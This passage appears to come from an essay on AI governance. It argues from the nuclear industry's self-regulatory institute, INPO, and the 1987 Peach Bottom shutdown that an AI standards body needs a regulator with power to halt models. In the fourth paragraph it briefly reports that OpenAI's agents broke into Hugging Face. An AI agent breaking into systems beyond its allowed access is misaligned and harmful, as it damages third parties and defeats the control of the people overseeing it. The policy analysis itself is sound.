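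### The nuclear industry's institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that a private safety body can work without a government supervisor. American utilities founded it in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent. Its inspectors visit each plant, rate it and report to the utility's chief executive. The executives then meet and hear every plant's rating, which embarrasses those whose plants rank lowest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not approve INPO's standards or choose its board.

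Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how this works when a company resists. INPO had criticized the plant for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that their management was the problem, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO seems to have understood the plant better than the government did, but its advice had much more effect after the government shut it down.

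INPO is therefore an unsupervised body in a heavily regulated industry. A utility can ignore its advice, but it can't run a reactor without a federal license, and its insurer will ask for INPO's assessment. Insurance alone would not be enough, since the private market covers a plant for only $500 million, less than it covers a single airliner for. The Standards Authority would have neither a licensing agency nor an established insurance market behind it.

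The utilities also barely competed, since most had local monopolies in 1979, and each knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country. AI developers compete for the same customers, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its rivals kept selling their models. A serious enough accident might convince AI developers, as the utilities were convinced, that one company's failure could hurt them all.

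INPO's success suggests that the Standards Authority could do without a supervisor if its members had a regulator. Legislators could write a law that applied directly to the companies and let a government agency stop any model that fails the body's review. The laws in California, New York and Illinois would help such a body, but none of them gives anyone the power to order a shutdown, as the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom.
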